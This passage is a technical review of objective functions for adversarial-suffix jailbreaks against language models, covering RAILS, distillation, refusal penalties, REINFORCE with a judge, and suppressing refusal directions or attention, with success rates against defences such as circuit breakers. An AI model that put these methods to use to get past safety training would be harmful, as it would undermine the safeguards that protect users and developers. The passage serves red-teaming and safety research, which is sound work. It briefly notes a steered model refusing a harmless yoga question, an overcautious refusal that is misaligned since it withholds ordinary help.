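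RAILS, a search method that needs no gradients, builds the penalty into the loss itself. In the paper that introduced it in January 2026, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, define the loss of the $k$-th target token as

$$\ell_k^{\text{AR}} = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model's top choice missed the target before position } k \\ -\log p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

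with $C = 100$. The first mismatched token keeps its ordinary loss, and each token after it costs 100. The search minimises a mixture of this strict loss and the standard one:

$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{AR}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{standard}}$$

If both parts are averages over the target, A scores 68.5 and B scores 1.05. A fails at the first word, so the strict part assigns a loss of 100 to each of the other three words, even though the model would give them high probability. The penalty is so large that the search in effect ranks suffixes by how many target tokens come out right before the first error. Between suffixes that fail at the same point, the loss on the tokens up to that point matters most. For A, the first word has ten times the weight of each later one, because the later words count only through the standard part.

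The loss jumps when the model's top choice changes, and a gradient can't predict that jump, so RAILS tries random replacements and computes the loss of each. It needs only one run of the model per candidate, because a teacher-forced run gives the model's top choice at every position up to the first mismatch.

Despite this design, the strict loss contributed little in Nurlanov and colleagues' test. On Llama-2-7B, with a 20-token suffix and 250,000 evaluations, the full method succeeded on 80% of requests (±2 points) with the strict loss and 77% (±1 point) without it. The core search with a single prompt chosen by loss reached only 42%, about the same as GCG's 45%.

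Nearly all the improvement came from how RAILS chooses which prompts to try. It records every candidate from the search, selects 100 and uses an automatic judge to check the model's full responses to them. The candidates with the lowest losses are often near-copies of one another from the same part of the search, so RAILS selects only 50 for their low loss. For the other 50, it picks random steps of the search and takes the best suffix from each. This raised success at the checking stage from about 78% to 86%.

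The success rates in RAILS's main tests all match whole numbers of requests out of 41, so a gain of eight percentage points probably means success on three or four more requests. The gain is still consistent with Liao and Sun's finding that suffixes with higher losses often work when the one with the lowest loss fails. The test of the strict loss is also limited, because a method that tries 100 varied prompts and reads the responses can compensate for a poor ranking. The strict loss might matter more to a tester who tries only the lowest-loss prompt.

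### When a different weighting can help

Reweighting is most likely to help when the tester wants the exact target text, such as a fixed message in a prompt injection. Every token then matters, and under greedy decoding the margin loss with a small margin comes close to measuring whether the model outputs that text.

Even so, the standard loss can be enough. Hayase and colleagues tried to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo produce 574 exact strings, with a budget of one dollar per string. They succeeded with 97.9% of the strings that were no longer than the 20-token prompt. Longer strings failed more often. The researchers then doubled the prompt length and the budget for the 39 long strings that had failed, and all 39 succeeded.

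The starting prompt made a large difference. Hayase and colleagues usually began with a prompt that already repeated the target, which worked immediately for 28% of the strings. When they began with random tokens, only two of the first 20 strings succeeded. The optimiser also mattered. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN minimised the same loss but produced at most one of 574 strings exactly, whereas Hayase and colleagues' method produced 79%. A tester who can't force an exact text may therefore gain more from a better starting point or a stronger search than from a new weighting.

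A weighting such as mellowmax should also help when the loss stays high on a single token, because it directs the search to that token wherever it is in the target. But changing the target may be easier than forcing the token, as Sitawarin and colleagues found when they added the missing space to the target for Llama-2.

Reweighting the tokens can't fix a target that poorly represents the real goal. In one of Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, people judged 37 attacks successful, but only six of those responses repeated the target string. Some of the others differed only in a contraction, such as "here's" for "here is", and some began directly with the content. A strict loss penalizes such answers most. If the library assistant opens with "Here's a limerick" instead of "Here is a limerick", RAILS's loss assigns a penalty of 100 to every target token after the mismatch,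 even if a perfect limerick follows.

The opposite error is to reward a suffix when the model produces the target but then fails to carry out the request. Each of these losses reaches its minimum once the model assigns probability 1 to every target token, whether it then writes the limerick or apologises.

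## What if the loss scores the response and not a fixed text?

A token-forcing loss scores only the target text, so researchers have tried to include the rest of the answer in the objective. Some objectives push the model to imitate one that doesn't refuse, and some penalise refusals. Others use a judge to score the model's own answers, or optimise a safety classifier's verdict.

### Imitating a copy that doesn't refuse

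In 2024, Thompson and Sklar replaced most of the token-forcing loss with distillation, a training technique in which one model learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. They fine-tuned a copy of the tested model on 2,500 compliant answers so that it stopped refusing. In the library assistant example, the copy would write limericks when asked. The copy receives the plain request and writes the first part of an answer. The search then looks for a prompt that makes the tested model's next-token probabilities resemble the copy's at every position in that text.

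Let $q_i(v)$ be the probability that the copy gives to token $v$ at position $i$, and $p_i(v)$ the probability that the tested model gives it after the adversarial prompt. For a text of $K$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_D = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v} q_i(v) \log p_i(v)$$

If the copy gave probability 1 to every token it generated, this would be the ordinary token-forcing loss, averaged over tokens. Usually the copy spreads probability over several tokens. Suppose that after "Here is a", it gives "limerick" a probability of 0.5, "short" 0.3 and "funny" 0.2, and generates "limerick". Token forcing would push the probability of "limerick" to 1, whereas the distillation loss is lowest when the tested model gives the same three probabilities as the copy. The derivative of this loss with respect to the raw score for $v$ is $p_i(v) - q_i(v)$, which is zero for every token once the two models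 agree. Matching the distribution is a looser requirement than matching one token because the search doesn't have to suppress alternative wordings that the copy would also use.

The lowest possible loss at this position is 1.03, the entropy of the copy's distribution. A token-forcing loss of 1.03 would mean the target token had a probability of only 0.36, so the values of the two losses aren't comparable.

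In another respect, distillation is stricter. A model that always wrote "limerick" here would have an infinite loss, because it would give no probability to "short" or "funny", although its answers might be just as good. Averaged over all the texts that the copy might write, and apart from the division by $K$, the distillation loss equals

$$\sum_{y} q(y)\,\big(-\log p(y \mid x_s)\big)$$

This is an average of token-forcing losses, weighted by how likely the copy is to write each text. The gradient of the real goal is a similar average, but its weights come from the tested model's successful answers, which are hard to sample. The copy produces successful answers readily, but it may assign them different probabilities than the tested model does under attack.

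Thompson and Sklar wanted distillation to solve several problems with token forcing. Text from a model closely related to the tested one is less likely to contain words that the tested model would almost never use. The loss also covers the answer itself, not only the promise to answer, so a model that promises to answer and then refuses gets a worse score. Their objective still forces the first few tokens and applies distillation only to the rest.

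The tester needs the model's weights and has to fine-tune the copy, although a developer may already have a version without refusal training to use instead. The copy is run without the adversarial prompt, so the tester can compute the copy's probabilities once for each request. Scoring a candidate then takes one run of the tested model, as in token forcing. A complete attack on a model with seven or eight billion parameters took 15 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

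On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, the method succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 56% for GCG. But the method changed the optimiser and the prompt length as well as the loss. The new search could insert and delete tokens, kept a list of its best prompts, and could place text before the request as well as after it. The prompts could also grow, and Thompson and Sklar found that longer prompts reached lower losses. They judged success with GPT-4o, whereas some earlier papers had searched responses for set phrases.

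One difference made their task harder, because their objective also rewarded natural-looking text, which restricts the search. Their prompts had an average perplexity of 33, compared with more than 100,000 for GCG. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean token loss, so a lower value means more predictable text. The 40-point gain therefore shows that the method as a whole works, but not how much distillation contributed.

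They also expected distillation to produce prompts that generalise better, because distillation doesn't require exact wording. A single prompt optimised on ten requests and three models worked on 88% to 90% of unseen requests to those models. It generalised poorly to other models, working on only 3% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 12% to 15% of requests to three versions of GPT-4.

### Making refusals less likely

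*Don't Say No* (2024) builds on the observation that refusals are more predictable than compliant answers because they reuse a small number of phrases. A limerick about otters, for example, can begin in many ways. The paper therefore adds a second term to the token-forcing loss. This term rises with the probability of phrases such as "sorry, I cannot" at any position in the response.

The paper penalises a refusal $r$ with the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p(r))$, which earlier researchers had developed to steer language models away from unwanted text. Reversing the sign of the refusal's token-forcing loss, which means adding $\log p(r)$, doesn't work well because a logarithm has no lower limit. The table compares the two penalties for a single refusal token.

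| Probability of refusal token | $\log p$ | $-\log(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 0.000001 |

Reducing the refusal's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million lowers the first penalty by 9.2. Raising the target's probability from one in ten thousand to certainty would lower the loss by the same amount, even though the refusal was already rare. A search could therefore keep lowering the total loss while the target became less likely. The unlikelihood loss falls by only 0.01 over the same range and can never go below zero.

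The gradients differ in the same way. With respect to the refusal token's raw score, the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$, and the derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ is $p$. The first penalty's gradient is therefore largest when the refusal token is very unlikely and close to zero when it is nearly certain, while the reverse is true of the second.

Both versions need a weight that balances the penalty against the rest of the loss. If the weight is too small, the penalty won't steer the search away from refusals. If it is too large, the search may find prompts that avoid the listed phrases by producing nonsense or a refusal in different words.

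On Llama-2, the combined loss gave higher success rates than GCG, both on average and in the best run. On Vicuna and Mistral, both methods came close to 100%, so there was little room for improvement. *Don't Say No* also gave more weight to the earlier target tokens, so the gain on Llama-2 may not come from the refusal penalty alone.

TAO-Attack, the 2026 method from Xu and colleagues, applies the penalty after the target text, which is where the model might change its mind. The researchers first collect refusals by sending the request with random suffixes. If $r$ is one of these refusals, the loss in the first stage is

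$$L_1 = -\log p(t \mid x_s) + \alpha \log p(r \mid x_s, t)$$

For the library assistant, the second term makes "I cannot help with that" less likely immediately after "Sure, here is a limerick about otters". The search targets one refusal until the loss stops improving, then moves to the next.

The second stage begins when the model actually writes the target. Let $o$ be the text that the model has just written after it. The loss becomes

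$$L_2 = -\log p(t \mid x_s) + \beta \log p(o \mid x_s, t)$$

If the assistant promises a limerick but gives a biscuit recipe, this loss makes the recipe less likely. A better response might replace it, but the formula doesn't specify one. The loss would make a good limerick less likely too, so the search has to stop as soon as it finds one. If refusals keep returning, the method goes back to the first stage.

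Both stages use the unbounded penalty that *Don't Say No* avoided. Xu and colleagues limit its influence with a weight of 0.2, but that may not always be enough. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and a replacement in the suffix lowers the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.1. As the formula is written, the weighted penalty falls by 6.4, so the search would accept that replacement even if it also cut the probability of the target from 0.9 to 0.002. A lower probability for one exact refusal also doesn't mean that the model refuses less, since the probability may move to a paraphrase. Using several refusals reduces this problem but can't remove it.

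The extra terms require the model to process more text for each candidate. On Xu and colleagues' hardware, a step took 6.1 seconds in the first stage and 7.1 in the second, compared with 5.7 for I-GCG, an earlier refinement of GCG designed to make the model describe its own answer as harmful.

With up to 1,000 steps per request and the same starting suffix, TAO-Attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B, compared with 68% for I-GCG. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 100% for TAO-Attack and 80% for I-GCG. Both reached 100% on Qwen2.5-7B, but TAO-Attack took an average of 21 steps and I-GCG took 66. TAO-Attack also uses a new rule for choosing replacement tokens, so the loss is not the only difference between the two methods.

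An ablation on Llama-2 comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. The success rate was 65% with the new replacement rule and I-GCG's kind of target. It rose to 100% when Xu and colleagues added the refusal penalty and stopped asking the model to call its answer harmful. They credit the penalty, but they also say the old target conflicted with the model's safety training, so removing it may have helped too.

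Adding the second stage left the success rate at 100% and reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243. Since each second-stage step takes longer, the total time could have fallen by about 7% or risen by about 8%, depending on how many steps the search spent in that stage.

### Scoring the model's own answers

A tester who has a judge can try to optimise its average score directly. Geisler and colleagues do this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992. If $R(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$, the objective is

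$$J(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_s)\, R(y)$$

The judge compares the answer with the original request, so $R(y)$ doesn't depend on the suffix. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_s)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_s)$$

This is an average over answers that the model itself gives, so the tester can estimate it from $K$ samples:

$$\nabla J(s) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(R(y_k) - b_k\big)\, \nabla \log p(y_k \mid x_s)$$

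Here $b_k$ is the average score of the other $K-1$ answers. Subtracting it leaves the estimate's expected value unchanged, because the average of $\nabla \log p(y \mid x_s)$ over all answers is zero, but it usually makes the estimate less noisy. The judge supplies only numbers, so the tester doesn't have to differentiate through the judge or the text generation.

Each term in the estimate is a token-forcing gradient for an answer the model has just given. Suppose the library assistant gives four answers, and only the first is a limerick, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer then has a weight of 1, and each of the others has a weight of −1/3. The search makes the limerick more likely and the three failures less likely. This combines a target with a penalty on refusals, but both use answers the model currently writes instead of fixed text.

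The negative terms could in principle fall without limit, like the penalty in TAO-Attack. Repeated sampling reduces this risk, because a failed answer that becomes rare soon stops being sampled. The quantity being estimated is also bounded, because it is an average score between 0 and 1.

The estimate has high variance when compliance is rare. Usually all four answers fail and every weight is zero, but when one is a limerick, the estimate changes abruptly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples, and the model has to generate each one in full.

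Geisler and colleagues therefore choose most of their samples deliberately. At each step, they use up to four answers:

- a fixed compliant opening, which the model extends
- the model's most likely answer, found by greedy decoding
- one random answer
- the best successful answer found so far, if there is one

They also adjust the weights so that the search moves away from the current answers when all of them fail. The fixed opening gets a score of at least 0.5 even if the judge gives it zero, so the early search resembles token forcing with a penalty on whatever the model currently writes. Once the model complies in its own words, that answer becomes a new target. In one run on Llama-3, a randomly sampled answer succeeded at step 7 and the most likely answer at step 17. The fixed opening then became less likely again, because the search no longer depended on it.

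This makes the search practical but biases the estimate, because the four answers aren't a random sample. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge the bias and say they kept the simpler version because it worked.

REINFORCE also makes each step slower. On an H100, an ordinary GCG step took 1.3 seconds, while a REINFORCE step took 2.6 seconds when the answers were short refusals and 13.2 seconds when they were long and harmful. Most of the extra time goes on choosing among the 512 candidate suffixes, because the model has to compute the probabilities of several long answers for each one. The candidates share the same sampled answers and judge scores, so the attack doesn't have to generate new answers for all 512.

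The next table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench requests. Both columns give results for the GCG optimiser with 500 steps, apart from some changes needed for the new loss.

| Model | Token forcing | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama-2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps favours REINFORCE, because it uses more computation per step. But when Geisler and colleagues gave ordinary GCG 5,000 steps and compared the methods by running time, REINFORCE was still ahead for most time budgets on Llama-3.

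They also used openings selected by AdvPrefix as fixed targets, to test how much of the gain a better target could provide. They ran the comparison on Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers.

| Model | Fixed opening | Token forcing | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Standard | 35% | 73% |
| Llama-3 8B | AdvPrefix | 70% | 81% |
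| With circuit breakers | Standard | 2% | 23% |
| With circuit breakers | AdvPrefix | 14% | 48% |

On the undefended model, changing the target while keeping the token-forcing loss gave nearly the same result as changing the loss while keeping the standard target. On the defended model, neither change was enough alone. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50% on the defended model. The 50% comes from runs that started from the undefended model's successful answers, and it covers only requests that had such an answer.

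On Llama-3, random sampling alone contributed little to the gain, as one would expect when nearly all the samples are refusals. Adding a random answer to the fixed opening raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%, and extending the opening didn't help either. Including the best successful answer raised the rate to 56%, and adding the most likely answer raised it to 73%.

The REINFORCE loss helps mainly by ranking candidate replacements better, and its gradient matters less. When Geisler and colleagues proposed replacements at random and used the REINFORCE loss only to choose among them, the attack still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. Proposing replacements with the token-forcing gradient and choosing among them with the REINFORCE loss also worked well.

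REINFORCE comes closest to the real goal because its objective is the probability of success, as measured by the judge. For the same reason, the search will exploit any mistake the judge makes consistently. The GCG experiments used the same judge to guide the search and to measure the final success rate. Geisler and colleagues report no systematic problems in a random selection of responses, but one of the published successes is a guide that opens by advising the reader to avoid illegal material.

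Their experiments with a different optimiser, projected gradient descent (PGD), provide a better check because the search used a smaller judge than the final evaluation did. When the smaller judge scored the first 128 tokens of each answer, REINFORCE's average success rate over the five models was 18 percentage points higher than token forcing's. The advantage was 9 points when the final judge scored answers of the same length, and 16 points when it scored 512 tokens. Errors by the smaller judge therefore don't fully explain the improvement, but the size of the measured improvement depends on the judge and on how much of the answer it scores. Both judges came with HarmBench and may share some errors.

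### Removing the target string

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, also start from the real goal but avoid estimating it from samples. They use a safety classifier that gives a response a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. If $G(x_s)$ is the model's response and $C$ the classifier's score, the objective is

$$\max_s \; C\big(G(x_s)\big)$$

The response is a sequence of discrete tokens, so this objective has no useful gradient with respect to the prompt. The method therefore alternates between improving a response and improving the prompt. It first represents the model's current response as continuous scores over tokens, which can change by small amounts. Gradient descent adjusts these scores until the classifier rates the response as more unsafe, with a penalty for moving too far from the original meaning. A second optimisation changes the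 suffix to minimise the mean squared difference between the model's own output scores and the adjusted ones.

The tester doesn't write a target text, and the response doesn't have to start with any particular opening. Each round still has a target, which is the adjusted scores. This resembles changing the target during a search, except that the new target comes from the classifier's gradient and the model never has to produce a successful answer first.

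Huang and colleagues prove that solving the two problems in turn also solves the original one. The proof treats prompts and responses as continuous and assumes that the first step finds the most unsafe response that some allowed prompt can produce. Finding that response is as hard as the original problem. In practice, the method only encourages the adjusted response to stay close to the current one, and the proof doesn't guarantee that any real prompt will produce the adjusted response.

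The objective also barely measures whether the response answers the request. The penalty on meaning compares the new response with the model's current response, which may be a refusal, and the classifier's score in the formula depends only on the response. An unsafe answer to a different request could therefore score well.

The method took 4.8 hours to optimise prompts for the AdvBench requests on Llama-3, while GCG took 42.8 hours for the same number of steps, partly because GCG evaluates hundreds of candidates at every step. COLD-Attack, which also uses continuous optimisation, took 2.7 hours.

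The main experiments covered five open models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. After 100 steps on 100 AdvBench requests, the success rate averaged 96.8% over two judges. It was about 91% on 100 HarmBench requests. On the AdvBench requests, GCG reached 39% on Llama-3 with one judge and 24% with the other.

Stopping every method after 100 steps disadvantages those that need more, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each rival's usual settings. The best rival, AdvPrefix, averaged 73.8%. But in that comparison, GCG and AdvPrefix stopped as soon as a response contained no refusal phrases, even if the answer was useless, while the new method continued until it found a response that counted as unsafe, so part of its lead may come from a better stopping rule. The new method also used a different optimiser, and no experiment changed only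 the loss.

One of the two judges was also the classifier that guided the search, but the other wasn't, and the results hardly changed when Huang and colleagues guided the search with different classifiers. Success rates on Llama-3 were lower when three general-purpose models judged the responses: 82% with GPT-4o, 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average of 67% was still the highest of any method Huang and colleagues tested. The lead over PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite prompts, was about 15 percentage points with these judges and 31 with the second of the original judges.

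The results for GCG raise a further doubt. Using GCG's usual settings and AdvBench requests on Vicuna-7B, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of 28% with one judge and 21% with another. Xu and colleagues measured 98% on the same version of Vicuna with AdvBench requests, and Geisler and colleagues measured 86% with HarmBench requests and the second judge. Huang and colleagues attribute such differences to better-defended models and stricter settings for generating responses. Better defenses can't explain the differences on Vicuna, because the model was the same.

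## What if the loss acts on the model's internal states?

The losses described so far score text the model might write. A tester who has the weights can also measure the model's internal states as it processes the prompt, and search for a suffix that weakens an internal signal for refusal or changes which parts of the prompt affect the answer.

### One direction that carries refusal

At every token, a language model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it. Its value at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. The component of an activation $h$ along a direction $\hat r$, where $\hat r$ is a vector of length 1, is the projection $\hat r^\top h$.

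Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

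They repeated this at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the answer, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate instructions. For the library assistant, the two groups would be requests for limericks and ordinary questions.

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, they erased it from every activation:

$$h' = h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$$

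For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the projection is 2 and the new activation is $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is zero. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Adding $r$ to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Erasing a refusal direction makes attacks succeed more often than erasing a random one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took a refusal direction from Mamba and mapped it into the activations of Mistral, which has a different architecture. Attacks on Mistral succeeded 60% of the time with this direction erased, compared with 27% with a random direction erased.

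A single direction doesn't account for all refusals, however. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) compared erasing one direction with erasing between two and seven. Erasing more than one raised success on HarmBench from 81% to 88% on Qwen-7B and from 15% to 88% on Llama-3-8B. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), one direction was enough for smaller Qwen3 models, while the 8B model needed at least three to exceed 50% success. A search that suppresses one direction may therefore leave much of a model's refusal behaviour in place.

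Adversarial suffixes can suppress the refusal direction even when the search doesn't target it. Arditi and colleagues appended one successful suffix to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. At the last token before the answer, the activations lost most of their alignment with the refusal direction and came to resemble those for harmless instructions. Random suffixes of the same length had little effect. The result covers only one suffix on one small model, but it suggested a more direct objective that acts on the activations themselves.

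### Adding the direction to the loss

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add the projection to the token-forcing loss. (This is a different team from the one behind *NonTextual Target Attack*.) Their method, IRIS, minimises

$$L(s) = -(1-\beta)\log p(t \mid x_s) + \beta \sum_{h} (\hat r^\top h)^2$$

where the sum covers the activations at the last prompt token in every layer. With $\beta = 0$, this is ordinary token forcing. With $\beta = 1$, the tester doesn't need a target text at all. Squaring the projection gives the second term a minimum at zero, so the search can't keep improving the score by pushing the projection further and further below zero.

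The idea came from an odd result with ordinary GCG. The researchers optimised a separate suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on every request. On Llama-2, suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. The 88% and 18% are optimistic because the best suffix was chosen using the same requests it was scored on. But even an average suffix had a higher success rate across all the requests than suffixes had on their own requests. The researchers suspected that the strongest suffixes were switching off refusal in general.

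Adding the activation term raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 2% to 50%, with the usual "Sure, here is" target and $\beta = 0.5$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.75 and changing the target to the model's own answer with the refusal direction erased each added a few points, for a final rate of 58%. Most of the gain came from the activation term, but the 2% baseline was unusually weak. Geisler and colleagues measured 35% for GCG on Llama-3, though with different requests and a different judge.

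The transfer tests applied the best suffix from the 50 training requests to 50 new requests. All the suffixes came from Llama-3. The table shows success rates with and without IRIS for two optimisers.

| Tested model | GCG | GCG with IRIS | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% |
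| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | not reported | 74% | 34% | 46% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | not reported | 90% | 70% | 56% |

IRIS improved transfer in every comparison except the last. The highest rates on OpenAI's models depended on AutoDAN, which starts from a handwritten prompt. With GCG, which doesn't need one, IRIS reached only 22% on GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

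The advantage shrank when the attacker could try all 50 suffixes. On o3-mini, a reasoning model, a single IRIS suffix succeeded on 66% of requests, compared with 40% for SCAV, an earlier attack that also uses activations. With 50 attempts per request, IRIS succeeded on 78% and SCAV on 80%. The activation term therefore seems most useful when one suffix has to work on many requests.

Judge errors may also have lowered IRIS's measured success rate. Some IRIS suffixes led models to answer in a foreign language or in code, and the researchers found that judges missed two to three times as many successes for IRIS as for other attacks.

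### Where in the model to apply it

A suffix can suppress the refusal direction in one place while later layers add it back. Penalising the projection onto that direction at every layer and token avoids this, but can dilute the signal from the activations that control refusal. Suppose a model has 32 layers and the prompt has 100 tokens, giving 3,200 activations, one per layer and token. If the squared projection is 100 at the activation that controls refusal and 1 at each of the others, the search can lower the total by 97% without changing the first.

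In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) tested several scopes on Llama-2-7B, using losses with no token-forcing term. They optimised one suffix per loss for 200 steps, using a direction from layer 14, and scored the responses in three ways. The simplest counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and the other two use safety classifiers.

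| What the search minimises | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no suffix) | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Token-forcing loss | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Squared projection at one layer and token | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Unsquared projection at one layer and token | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Squared projection at one layer, all tokens | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Squared projection at one token, all layers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
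| Squared projection at all layers and tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Nothing (direction erased directly) | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The paper's abstract concludes that suppressing refusal across all layers and tokens works better than targeting one layer and token. The abstract of an ICLR 2026 workshop version, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, has nearly the same wording but concludes that targeting one layer and token works better.

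In *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), an earlier course paper by the same three researchers, the single-site loss led by 82% to 75% on refusal phrases and by 6% to 0% on the HarmBench classifier. In that version, the researchers trained the activation-based suffixes on a different set of requests. With only one suffix per loss, chance or a change of training requests could reverse the order.

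The refusal-phrase scores are also weak evidence for either conclusion, because they count 39% of responses as successes even without a suffix. The single-site loss scored higher on the HarmBench classifier in both tables, but the success rates were 6% or less, so the difference means little. These experiments don't settle where a tester should apply the loss.

A suffix can fall far short of editing the model directly. Erasing the direction produced harmful answers to more than half of the requests, but no suffix did so for more than 9% on either classifier. The course paper also measured how far the activations were from those of a model with the direction erased. The optimised suffixes increased this distance from about 360 to between 380 and 430. A suffix changes many things besides the projection, and some of those changes may make the answer worse.

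More fundamentally, a low projection doesn't guarantee success, because harmless requests also produce one. A suffix can therefore lower the loss by making the model respond to a different request. If a suffix makes the library assistant treat a request for a limerick as a request for a biscuit recipe, the refusal signal disappears, but the assistant doesn't write the limerick. IRIS keeps a token-forcing term, which favors suffixes that keep the response on topic.

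### Drawing attention to the suffix

Attention carries information between tokens. Each layer splits it among several components called heads. For the token being processed, each head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. More weight on the suffix therefore leaves less for the request and the system prompt.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *AttnGCG*, noticed that attention to the suffix rises during an ordinary GCG search on Llama-2, along with the success rate. They added a term that rewards this directly:

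$$L(s) = w_t\,\big(-\log p(t \mid x_s)\big) - w_a\,\bar A(s)$$

Here $\bar A(s)$ is the average attention weight from the target tokens to the suffix tokens in the last layer, and $w_t$ and $w_a$ weight the two terms. The loss still includes the token-forcing term to keep attention to the request from falling too far, because the model has to answer it.

On 100 AdvBench requests and seven open models, the new loss raised the average success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 64.3% to 70.6%. The gain was 12 points on Gemma-7B and 10 on Llama-2-7B, but only three on Llama-3-8B. On the two Gemma models, the gap between the success rates measured by GPT-4 and by a simple search for refusal phrases narrowed from 23.5 to 15.5 points, so more of the answers that avoided a refusal were real successes. Transfer to closed models improved only slightly, from 42.7% to 45.5%.

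*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, focuses on the template tokens just before the answer. To measure the suffix's share of what attention adds there, let $Y$ be the total output of attention at the last template token in one layer, and $Y_{\text{suffix}}$ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

$$D = \frac{Y_{\text{suffix}}^\top Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

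For instance, if the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the request contributes $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$, so the suffix's dominance is 0.75 and the request's is 0.25. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers, the GCG suffixes accounted for nearly all of the output.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal. Across 350 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and success on many requests was 0.55. The researchers then added an attention term to the loss:

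$$L(s) = -\log p(t \mid x_s) - \alpha \sum A$$

The sum covers the attention weights from the template tokens to the suffix in most layers. Each suffix was optimised on a single request, and its success rate was measured on others.

| Model | Token forcing | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The extra term added no computation, unlike optimising a suffix on several requests at once. But a new loss may not be necessary, since starting ordinary GCG from a handwritten jailbreak usually improved universality by a similar amount, possibly because such prompts already have high dominance. The next section covers Ben-Tov and Sharif's later comparison at equal computation, which includes both activation and attention terms.

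### Cause or side effect?

A strong suffix might attract attention for some other reason, so the correlation doesn't show that attention makes these attacks work. To test whether it does, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking attention to the suffix from other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally.

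The researchers tested whether blocking worked only because it stopped the suffix from producing the compliant opening. They prefilled that opening and blocked the same route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the otherwise successful attacks still failed, so the information that passes through the template tokens does more than supply the first words of the answer.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, with 300 pairs, each containing a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one without changing its prompt. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

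These experiments show that the suffix acts through the template tokens, but not that greater dominance makes it stronger, because blocking that route removes the suffix's entire effect through those tokens. The results with the attention term are better evidence that dominance matters, because the term increased attention during the search and the suffixes became more universal.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, of the suffix properties it examined, how far a suffix moves activations away from the refusal direction was the strongest predictor of transfer. The paper's interventions also produced stronger attacks.

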